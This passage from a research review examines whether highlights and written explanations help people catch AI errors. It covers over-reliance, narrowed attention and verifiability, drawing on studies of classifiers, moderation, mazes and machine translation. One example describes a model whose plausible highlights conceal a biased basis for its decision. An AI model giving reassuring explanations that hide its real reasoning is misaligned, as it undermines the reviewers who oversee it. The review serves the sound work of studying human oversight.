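In a second experiment, workers judged more and longer abstracts, with useful highlights on 83% of the documents. Highlights cut the median time by 44% when each page held six abstracts, and by 34% when there were more pages with three abstracts each. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights. The comparison with six abstracts per page is flawed because the two groups may have differed in commitment. Of the workers offered highlights, 41% went ahead with the task, compared with 23% of the others. This difference also suggests that highlights made the work look less daunting.

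The researchers then tried highlights from three language tools of the time. Only 18% to 62% of these were useful, depending on the tool and the question, and the highlights did not significantly improve accuracy. One tool, a version of BERT trained to answer questions, looked for a supporting passage even when there was none. If an abstract has nothing to do with social technology, it is better to mark nothing, or to mark the sentence that states the real subject. Current models are much better at such judgments, but a tool that always marks something would still have this problem.

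How much text to mark is less clear. Kim and colleagues call it an open question, and neither study varied the amount while keeping the quality of the highlights the same. Ramírez and colleagues merged the highlights that several people had made for a document, shading words more darkly when more people had chosen them. Individual workers were no more accurate with these, but pooling their answers gave slightly better results than pooling answers from workers without highlights, possibly because the mistakes of workers with highlights were more independent of one another.

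### Quiz players of different skill

The same marks can also help one reviewer more than another. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested this with Quizbowl, a game in which a question appears word by word and players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Players gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one. The analysis covered 30 experienced players, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 online workers new to the game, who answered 600.

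Players had help from a simple search system, which found the Wikipedia page or old quiz question that best matched the words so far and guessed that document's subject. They saw a random combination of three aids: the system's top guesses with scores, snippets of the matching documents as evidence, and highlights on the question words that also appeared in those documents. If the evidence was on screen, the highlights marked its matching words too.

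Highlights were the most useful single aid for experts, while evidence was the most useful for novices. Experts gained more from having both, but novices did not. An expert who sees the key words of a question highlighted can often work out the answer from memory, whereas a novice is more likely to need the document. The evidence panel also showed the system's top guess, which a novice could copy. Experts who saw only highlighted question words had no guess to copy, so their improvement is harder to attribute to agreeing with a strong system.

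On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts saw a passage with the words "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" marked. All three answered correctly before half of the question had appeared, while the earliest correct answer from an expert without the evidence came after 72% of it had appeared. But marked evidence can also lead people to reject a correct answer. On another question, three experts rejected the system's correct guess of Copernicus after reading that the preface to his book "was not actually by him".

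With the aids, novices interrupted about as early as experts did but were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the system too much. However, experts competed against each other while novices played alone, so the setting may explain some of the difference. The results for novices are also imprecise because their 600 answers were spread over eight combinations of aids, or about 75 for each.

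### Sentence highlights with a confidence score

Highlights that show what influenced a model's decision have sometimes helped too. In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) asked 200 online workers whether films belonged to the genres a simple classifier had assigned from plot summaries. Half the assignments were wrong. Workers could click a genre to colour the sentences the classifier scored as most typical of it.

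| What people saw with the plot summary and genres | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 57.7% |
| Confidence score | 57.7% |
| Sentence highlights | 60.4% |
| Confidence score and sentence highlights | 62.2% |

The gain from highlights alone was not significant, but adding them to the confidence score produced a significant gain of 4.5 points. People became better at telling right assignments from wrong ones, with a $d'$ of about 0.7 instead of 0.5, estimated from the group averages. One film shows how the highlights could help. The classifier had wrongly labelled it "Crime", and the most strongly marked sentence described "an L.A. insurance agent with a problem on his hands". The word "agent" probably caused the error, which a reader can spot at once from the rest of the sentence.

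In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, the same researchers (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023) tested the same kind of highlighting on medical abstracts in a laboratory study of 30 people, most of whom had backgrounds in information science or biomedicine. Participants judged whether each abstract belonged to a topic such as mortality or surgery, and the classifier was again wrong half the time. With both highlights and confidence scores, participants were right 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% with neither. They also took longer, 120 seconds per abstract instead of 105.

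The difference in accuracy was not significant, but this doesn't contradict the gain for films. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the effect runs from 4 points worse to 10 points better, which includes that gain. The medical task may also have been harder to check. Some participants didn't know the terms in the abstract or what the topic covered, and colouring a sentence doesn't explain either. Others accepted a wrong topic because its keywords appeared in a marked sentence, even if that sentence wasn't about the research's main subject.

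### Explanations in words

A written explanation can give a reviewer the meaning of a marked passage as well as its location. This could matter in content moderation, where difficult posts often contain no offensive words to mark. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) showed 454 online workers 30 posts and had them choose one of four responses to each, from allowing the post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Some workers also saw a short written explanation that named the group a post targeted and the prejudice it implied, or gave a reason the post was harmless.

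| Explanation | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Written by the researchers | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by more than 7 points on both kinds of hard post. GPT-3.5's explanations gave no overall gain, and only 60% of them were right on the subtly toxic posts. One post was a joke that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of the workers who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

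The gain from the researchers' explanations is close to a best case, because the researchers knew the right answers and an explanation such as "uses profanity without prejudice or hate" nearly states the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right on 80% of the subtly toxic posts, so machine-written explanations were already improving. But the experiment had no group with highlights, so it can't show that written explanations work better than highlights.

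Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, compared highlights with written explanations more directly, with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with labelled highlights. In a post that called immigrants parasites, for example, the labels would identify "immigrants" as the target and the rest as a dehumanising comparison. The highlights came from human annotators, not a model, and the researchers deliberately made some of them wrong.

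The policy text made no difference to speed. The labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Neither changed accuracy significantly, even on the posts with wrong explanations. The professionals may have known the rules too well for the policy text to help, and 12% of them reported ignoring it completely.

So written explanations can fail just as highlights can. The policy text was the same for every post that broke a given rule. The explanations that helped in the two studies were specific to the post, whether they were sentences or labels on its words.

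### Feeling helped and being helped

Designers often ask users whether a display is helpful. In the article-matching experiment, most people in every highlight group said the highlights were helpful, including the SHAP and BERTSum groups, whose highlights had lowered their accuracy by about 10 points. Participants had no way of knowing how accurate they would have been without highlights.

The study of medical abstracts also found that the highlights and scores made people more confident but barely changed their accuracy. On a seven-point scale, average confidence rose from 3.7 to 5.2, and people's sense that they understood the system's predictions rose from 3.3 to 5.3. In interviews, 23 of the 30 participants said they used the highlights to double-check a decision they had already made. Someone who does this will often find a marked sentence that supports their decision, and will feel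 surer whether or not they are right.

Zhang and colleagues asked workers whether the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. Of those who read the researchers' explanations, 78.1% agreed, as did 77.1% of those who read GPT-3.5's. However, only the researchers' explanations had clearly improved people's decisions.

Favourable ratings are sometimes accurate. Of the professional moderators, 84% preferred the labelled highlights, which did make them faster. But people also give good ratings to harmful displays, so designers can't tell from ratings whether a display helps.

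### What the successes have in common

Marked text helps most clearly when the reviewer has a long text to search, can check the answer against that text, and sees marks chosen for their question. Matching summaries to articles meets all three conditions, as does a newer experiment on web pages. In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension in which Gemini 3 Flash answers a question and highlights the supporting text or images on the page. In a laboratory study, 92 students each checked eight answers, four with the highlights and references and four without.

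With highlights, the students accepted 86% of right answers instead of 71%, and rejected 70% of wrong ones instead of 60%. That corresponds to a rise in $d'$ from about 0.8 to 1.6, so they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more willing to accept answers. They were also about 6 seconds faster per task, but no faster on wrong answers.

Part of this gain came from supplying evidence rather than marking it. Half of the tasks involved several web pages, and the tool showed evidence it had captured along the way. One student without this evidence complained, "I can only see the output". The other tasks each involved a single long page that everyone could read. On these tasks, accuracy rose from 53%, hardly better than guessing, to 62%. Students also scrolled less and selected less text, which suggests that the highlights saved them some searching.

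Highlights that only support an answer are of limited use when the answer is wrong. *eTracer* (2026) also marks passages that contradict the answer. In its user study, 30 people could click on a sentence in an AI's response. Depending on the version, they saw no evidence, only supporting passages, or both supporting and contradicting passages. When the sources disagreed, only the last version alerted readers to the disagreement.

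Several earlier failures lacked at least one of the three features. Pafla and colleagues used highlights made by people, but the passages were short enough to read in full. Schmitt and colleagues marked relevant claims in news items, but readers couldn't check those claims without outside facts. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used long contracts that contained the answer, but the highlights showed what had influenced the model. This pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from looking back at a few studies that differed in many other ways.

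The professional moderators don't fit this pattern. They judged short social media posts, which left almost nothing to search, yet the labelled highlights still made them faster. The labels may have saved them a different kind of work. Even with a short post, a moderator has to decide who it targets and which part of the policy it might break, and the labels offered an answer to both questions. If so, marks can help even with short text if they save the reviewer a step that takes effort. However, the moderators gained only speed, and Calabrese and colleagues always showed the colours and labels together, so the labels might have worked just as well without any colour on the text.

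## Why reviewers trust marked words and overlook the rest

Highlights often fail to help, for at least five possible reasons. People may look only at the marked words, or misjudge what the marks mean. They may take sensible-looking marks as a sign that the decision is right. The marks may give them no way to check the decision, or checking may take more effort than it seems worth. The right fix depends on the cause. For example, changing the colours won't help a reviewer who lacks a fact needed to check the decision.

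### Looking only where the colour is

If highlights narrow people's attention, people should catch more problems in marked places and miss more elsewhere. The clearest evidence comes from pictures of chocolate. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tracked people's eyes as they looked for a damaged bar in a tray of 81. A simulated AI first announced whether the tray was faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. These results come from the second of two experiments, in which 30 people had five seconds per tray to find a small crack:

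| | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the box was on the crack | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Errors when the box was on an intact bar and the crack was elsewhere | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Trials of the second kind in which people looked at the crack | 74.9% | 53.6% |

The figures without boxes come from matching trials in which the researchers left the box out. When the box was in the wrong place, the share of trials in which people looked at the crack fell by 21 percentage points, and the share with errors rose by 25 points. Failing to look at the crack could therefore account for most of the added errors. Over the whole experiment, boxes still cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most boxes marked a real crack.

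Narrowed attention only partly explains the errors. In the trials with misplaced boxes, the AI had correctly called the tray faulty, so anyone who believed it would have been right. People apparently looked inside the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the AI was wrong. The misplaced boxes therefore caused under-reliance. The same habit worked well when the AI raised a false alarm about an intact tray. People then spent about half as long searching outside the box and made no more errors than they did without a box.

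There is less evidence on reading. In *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024), 12 people read short texts about animals, then answered a question about each from memory. When half the facts were highlighted, people felt more rushed than with plain text and answered about 40% of the questions correctly, which was not significantly different from their accuracy with plain text. The researchers also reported no significant difference in how long people looked at the highlighted facts.

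Huth and colleagues also describe two earlier eye-tracking studies. In 2007, Chi and colleagues found that about half of readers' fixations fell on highlighted areas, although that means little unless we know how much of the text was highlighted. In 2017, Yeari and colleagues found that highlights drew attention but that readers also looked at important words that weren't highlighted. None of these studies asked people to check an AI's decision.

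Narrowed attention could explain why false negatives rose in Carton and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where the model marked few or no words in comments it rated harmless. Without eye tracking, we can't tell whether people skipped the unmarked words or read them and judged them harmless.

### Misreading the colours

People who look at the right words may still misjudge the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word in a shade of red. Workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the shades at random, so workers judging by colour alone would have had no reason to rate long words differently from short ones.

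Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other factors also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be due to longer words getting a larger patch of colour. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also rose during the session and depended on how a word's shade compared with those of the other words in its sentence.

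People's own opinions also influenced their ratings, which were higher for words with strong positive or negative meanings. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". This is worrying if highlights are meant to expose flaws, because a model's reliance on a full stop is a flaw that a reviewer should notice.

Schuff and colleagues found the effects of word length, sentence length and time again with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. In a third study, 60 people saw real scores from integrated gradients, and word length again affected their ratings. This study also tested two remedies:

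- Bar charts showed each word's score as a bar in a separate area, so that a long word no longer got more colour. The effect of word length disappeared.
- Corrected colours used the first study's ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened them. This removed the drift in ratings over the session, but created a new distortion related to word length.

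Neither remedy removed most of the other effects. The study also measured only how people read the marks, so it is unknown whether bars would improve decisions. Misread shades can't explain every failure. In Kim and colleagues' article-matching experiment, marking three sentences in one solid colour, with no shades to misread, lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

People can also make a more basic mistake about what the marks describe. In a study of fake-review detection, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found that people took explanations to describe both the review itself and the AI's reasoning. But a word that influenced the AI may not be evidence that the review is fake. One participant wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol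 and colleagues instead propose pairing explanations so that people are less likely to infer things that an explanation doesn't convey.

### Taking a sensible highlight as a sign of a right decision

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read human intentions into highlights, much as if a colleague had marked the page. They may assume that the marks are a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything needed to make it, or that they are evidence chosen afterwards to support it. Someone who mistakes one-sided evidence for a summary will think it safe to ignore the rest of the text.

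Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model that wrongly rates this review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model rated it negative because it had learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. But its developers had also trained it to highlight the kind of words that people mark, so it highlights "disappointed". A reviewer would see an understandable mistake and miss the prejudice. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that developers shouldn't try to make highlights plausible, because a reviewer needs to understand the decision rather than be persuaded by it.

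One proposed model makes a decision from the full text, selects some words, then checks that those words alone lead to the same decision. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision even when it is wrong, so a reviewer can't treat that support as proof that the decision is right.

If plausible marks reassure people, they should make both right and wrong decisions look more correct. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) tested something close to this with 163 people and 24 photographs that a classifier had labelled wrongly. Each photograph appeared beside a similar one from the training data. In half the cases, boxes also marked the matching parts of the two photographs. For example, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the box marked a lemon.

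People rated how correct each label was on a five-point scale. For four ambiguous photographs, the average was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. This evidence is weak because Kenny and colleagues singled out the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings, and found the effect in only one of their two sets of photographs. Their one-tailed test gave $p = 0.036$, and the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. They also see the effect as desirable, since the pie did have lemons on it. The boxes may have helped people notice a reasonable basis for the label, rather than making a plainly wrong label look right.

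More direct support comes from a participant in Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues' contract study, who "leant slightly more towards" the AI's answer because it had highlighted the relevant area. Consistent with this, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong. In the chocolate experiment, people rejected correct announcements when the box looked wrong, which suggests that they judged the decision by its explanation.

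### Having no way to check the answer

Even a reviewer who isn't swayed by plausible marks may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is the main reason explanations fail. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For people and an AI to do better together than either does alone, people must be able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.
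2. An explanation helps with this only if it makes a particular answer easier to verify.
3. Most explanations, including attribution highlights, describe how the AI reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is right.
4. Such explanations will therefore rarely make people and AI together better than either alone.

To illustrate the third step, Fok and Weld use a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The AI rates the film review as positive. Highlights on the praise explain the mistake, but a reviewer has to read the rest of the text to discover it. By contrast, if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a reviewer can confirm the answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm. Fok and Weld say that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether such a highlight is faithful.

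Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and in all five, people and AI together beat either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the team also beat either alone when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. All the results fit the argument, but Fok and Weld already knew them when they classified the explanations. The table would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had done the classifying.

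The standard of success is also open to objection, because a display might help reviewers catch more errors, or catch them faster, without making the reviewer and AI together more accurate than a very accurate AI alone. The third step has exceptions too. In Qu and colleagues' film study, attribution highlights could expose a mistake by marking a sentence about an "insurance agent" as evidence of crime. Fok and Weld accept that a highlight can reveal a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a spot outside the lung, but think such cases are rare. They add that an AI can be right for the wrong reason, so a reviewer who rejects its answer because of a bad highlight may be rejecting a correct answer.

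An explanation can also help people check an answer without fully verifying it. Fok and Weld suggest that if an AI says a maze has a way out, marking 90% of the route would still save a person most of the work. They also make an untested prediction about an AI that says which of three exits is nearest. They expect that drawing only the route to that exit won't help much, because people can't compare it with the others, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit will. The equivalent for text would be to mark the best evidence for each possible answer, not just for the AI's choice.

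### When checking doesn't seem worth the effort

People who can check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simplified version of this idea is that a reviewer checks when

$$p\,r\,B > C$$

where $p$ is the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the AI is wrong, $r$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $B$ is the benefit of correcting it, and $C$ is the cost of checking.

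The researchers tested the idea with mazes. People had to say which of four exits was reachable, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. Some people also saw a coloured path to the AI's exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The coloured path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more work to follow, were no better than the AI's answer alone. When the path turned blue after going through a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

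Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In an experiment with 114 people, over-reliance was lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the error, checking earns an average of 10 extra cents per maze at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one, and few people would trace a route through a huge maze for that little.

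These experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the coloured path to help in the medium-sized mazes too, and it didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, which may be true, but the theory doesn't predict how hard a maze has to be for the path to help. The mazes were also unusually easy to check, because every wrong path contained a visible mistake. A highlighted passage in a contract has no such visible sign that the AI has misunderstood it.

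Fok and Weld count the maze results as support for their theory, because a coloured path lets people verify the answer. The two theories overlap, but they predict different results on easy tasks. A coloured path should help even in a small maze if only being able to verify the answer matters, but should help little there if effort matters, because the maze is easy to solve anyway. The results for small mazes favour the theory about effort, though people made so few mistakes in them that there was little over-reliance to reduce.

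*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also suggests that people save effort. The researchers hid an attention test in an explanation, and 87% of the participants given the test failed it. In every case, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. The researchers admit they hid the test too well, so the figure probably overstates how many people ignored the explanation.

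### A wrong answer with the right evidence marked

A hard case for all five theories is a wrong decision whose highlights fall on exactly the right evidence. In González, Bansal and colleagues' study, for example, many people wrongly accepted that baseball's National League has 30 teams, although the evidence sentence gave 30 as the total for two leagues and 15 for the National League. Suppose a display marks that whole sentence in one colour.

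Narrowed attention can't easily explain the mistake, since it would lead people straight to the sentence with the right answer. Misread shades can't easily explain it either, because there is only one shade. Fok and Weld's theory also fits poorly, because anyone can verify the answer by reading the sentence carefully for a few seconds.

Plausibility is a better explanation. The sentence comes from a relevant source, mentions the league and contains the number 30, so it seems to confirm the answer. But plausibility may work by affecting whether reviewers think checking is worth the effort. Someone who glances at the sentence and sees "30" will think an error unlikely, which lowers $p$, and may then decide not to spend even a few seconds reading carefully. In similar cases from the contract study, the model found the right clause but drew the wrong conclusion. Checking takes more work there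 because the reviewer has to interpret the clause, so $C$ is higher and $r$ is lower.

The five causes can work together. Plausible marks make an error seem less likely, missing facts make checking less useful, and long texts make it more laborious. Narrowed attention and misread colours affect which words people check once they start.

To separate these causes, researchers could give people the same wrong answers and texts and change one thing at a time:

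| Change to the display or task | Likely cause if people then accept fewer wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Move the marks to a problem they had missed | Narrowed attention |
| Show the same scores as bars instead of colours | Misread colours |
| Warn people that the marks would support a wrong answer just as well | Trust in plausible marks |
| Add the fact needed to check the answer | No way to check |
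| Pay more for correct decisions | Too little reward for the effort |

Some of these changes could work for more than one reason. A warning might make people more suspicious in general, so the experiment should also include correct answers and measure sensitivity ($d'$) separately from response bias. Eye tracking would also help separate the explanations. If people look at the deciding words only when paid more, they were probably saving effort. If they look at those words and still accept the wrong answer, narrowed attention isn't the problem.

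### Making people think first

If people accept answers too quickly, a display could make them stop and think, for example by delaying the explanation or requiring them to decide before seeing the advice. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which these measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so at least part of the effect was a shift in response bias. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

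Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third apartment experiment gives some support for having people decide first, because those who did were better at correcting the model's mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants chose correctly 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. Everyone in that study decided first, so the improvement shows that the suggestion and explanation helped, but not that deciding first did. In the contract study, participants still accepted many wrong answers despite the delay.

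Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, recommends the kind of explanation Fok and Weld favour. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

Prompting every user to think harder could waste the time of those who already check carefully. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior that could identify who needs a prompt. They gave 77 people a chatbot based on GPT-4 and planted plausible falsehoods in its answers. People who relied on it too much tended to skip reading the task carefully and to copy and paste whole sections. Those who relied on it less read the task first and edited what they pasted.

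Liu and colleagues hope software could use these signs to step in only when necessary, but they haven't tested that. One of their findings suggests that making people doubt an answer won't always be enough. Some people who relied too much on the chatbot hesitated over a false answer and asked it follow-up questions, but accepted the answer anyway.

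## Marking likely errors in text written by AI

A chatbot's answer usually makes many claims, and a reviewer has to find the wrong ones. Error highlights mark the answer, not the text the model read, so their faithfulness matters less than whether they mark real mistakes.

Marking a correct phrase as a likely error wastes the reviewer's time or prompts a needless change, and an unmarked error may get less attention than it would have in text with no highlights. But error highlights give the reviewer a reason to doubt a wrong answer. This may be an advantage over attribution highlights, which can make a wrong answer look well supported.

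### How tools find likely errors

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." She won the physics prize in 1903, so a good tool would mark only the year.

The cheapest method uses token probabilities, as TokenScope does. To score a word made of several tokens, the tool has to combine their probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, score a word of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ as

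$$u = 1 - \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

If a model splits "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty" and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the word scores 0.26. The score rises whenever the model has several plausible ways to continue. For example, "physicist" can get a moderate score even though it is correct, because "scientist" would also fit.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and see which claims change. If some answers give 1901 and others 1903 or 1911, the year gets a high uncertainty score, while "Polish physicist" gets a low one because nearly every answer agrees on it. This compares claims instead of single words, but it takes 10 to 20 times as much computing. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the result of this sampling from the model's internal activity while it writes a single answer. In tests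 on five open models, the network gave an uncertain phrase a higher score than a certain one 91% to 94% of the time. A phrase counted as uncertain if the model's other answers did not support it, whether or not it was false.

Developers can also train a detector on errors that people have marked. XCOMET, a detector for translations, reads the original and the translation and marks phrases as minor, major or critical errors. A general-purpose language model can do a similar job with suitable instructions. The prompt in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) contains a question, an answer and a reference passage, with instructions to tag any words in the answer that the passage doesn't support.

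In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a prompted detector's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 errors that people had marked, though often with different boundaries. Marks that ran too long included 23 extra words on average, and marks that stopped short left out 31. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the missed errors to mistakes by the human annotators. If that is right, the detector found about 89% of the real errors. This estimate favors the detector, because the same check might also have removed some of the errors it found.

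Finally, the model can mark its own answer, either by giving a confidence level for each step or by tagging specific facts as it writes.

### When the marks support the answer

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of self-tagging called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the matching facts in its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. The display turns the tags into colours. These colours show which facts the answer uses, not where it may be wrong, so they are a useful contrast to error highlights.

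The researchers recruited 63 students to check answers to arithmetic problems and reading-comprehension questions. Each student judged 10 answers from a pool of 120 written by models released in 2024. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the colours, and the other saw the same answers with the tags removed. Everyone had up to two minutes per answer and no scratch paper.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
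|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct judgments when the answer was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Response bias ($c$) | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The last two rows apply the formulas for $d'$ and $c$ to the study's averages. With highlights, students were more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Over-reliance rose from 28% to 45%.

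Whether overall accuracy rises or falls depends on how often the model is wrong. If a share $w$ of its answers are wrong, highlights change the reviewer's accuracy by

$$5.7(1-w) - 17.4w$$

percentage points. This is zero when $w$ is about 0.25, so highlights raise accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Accuracy rises from 78.2% to 81.5%, because the reviewer rejects 140 right answers instead of 191. But 45 wrong answers get through instead of 28. The reviewer avoids about three false alarms for each extra error that slips past, which is a bad bargain if an error is more than three times as costly as a false alarm.

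Nguyen and colleagues made a similar estimate for 17 sets of test questions and reported an average gain of 3.3 points. Part of that gain comes from the models rather than the reviewers, because tagging also made the models more accurate. On a spatial-reasoning test where the models got only 47% to 72% of questions right, they estimated a loss for all five models.

The study is small, and students' results varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95% interval for the drop on wrong answers runs from about 4 to 31 points, so highlights probably did hurt performance on those answers. The gain on right answers and the fall in $d'$ could both be due to chance. The scoring may also have exaggerated the difference between the groups, because the researchers counted an answer as judged "incorrect" when a student ran out of time. Students without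 highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would make them look better on wrong answers and worse on right ones.

The mistakes that fooled students show how highlighting supporting facts can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of an American football game. The passage described three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two", so a student who compared the answer with the highlights would have found that they agreed. In another case, the model highlighted the right numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097, an error the highlights did not reveal.

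### Errors in translations

Professional translators often correct machine translations, so error highlights could save them time. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 professionals, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. They corrected the open translation model NLLB's translations of 64 documents, a mix of social media posts and biomedical abstracts.

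For each language, three translators worked without highlights and three with each of these kinds:

- marks on the words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
- marks from XCOMET, the trained detector
- marks based on the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of its network switched off and marked words whose probability varied most.

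No kind of highlight consistently made translators faster, and speed depended more on the individual translator. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of translators were slower with highlights than they were without them, some taking twice as long. The same proportion were faster with highlights on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly fix an awkward phrase marked in a post.

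Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, whereas Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less. To test whether the highlights were finding problems or just attracting edits, the researchers took the edits of translators who had seen no highlights and checked where the highlights would have fallen. In Italian, the highlights still matched the edits well, so many of them marked real problems. In Dutch, the match was weaker than among translators who had seen the highlights. For Dutch highlights based on earlier translators' changes, edits were 4.3 times as likely inside the highlights as outside when translators could see them, but only 2.6 times as likely when they couldn't. Dutch translators seem to have shifted some of their effort to the highlighted words, the same narrowing of attention that eye tracking showed with damaged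 chocolate bars.

Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without. Highlights based on uncertainty covered all 13 errors, and the other kinds covered at least 62% of them. This is encouraging, but 13 blatant errors are a narrow test, and only six people worked without highlights.

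Most of the translators thought the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Another began to ignore the marks and check every sentence after noticing that they missed some errors. People usually rate highlights as more helpful than they are, but these professionals apparently rated them as less helpful than they were. They were unconvinced even by marks based on changes that earlier translators had made, so more accurate detectors may not be enough to make translators want the marks.

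Many users of machine translation, unlike translators, can't read a marked phrase and decide whether it is wrong. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked English speakers who knew little or no Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each of the 72 participants in the analysis judged whether 20 translations were safe to share. Half were safe, and half needed review by a bilingual person. Participants decided first without help, then again with one of four aids.

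| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Good translations approved | Bad translations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights from XCOMET | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written assessment by Llama 3 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation back into English | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

The last aid listed questions about the message with two answers to each, one based on the English original and one based on a machine translation of the Spanish back into English. If the answers differed, the Spanish translation had probably changed the meaning.

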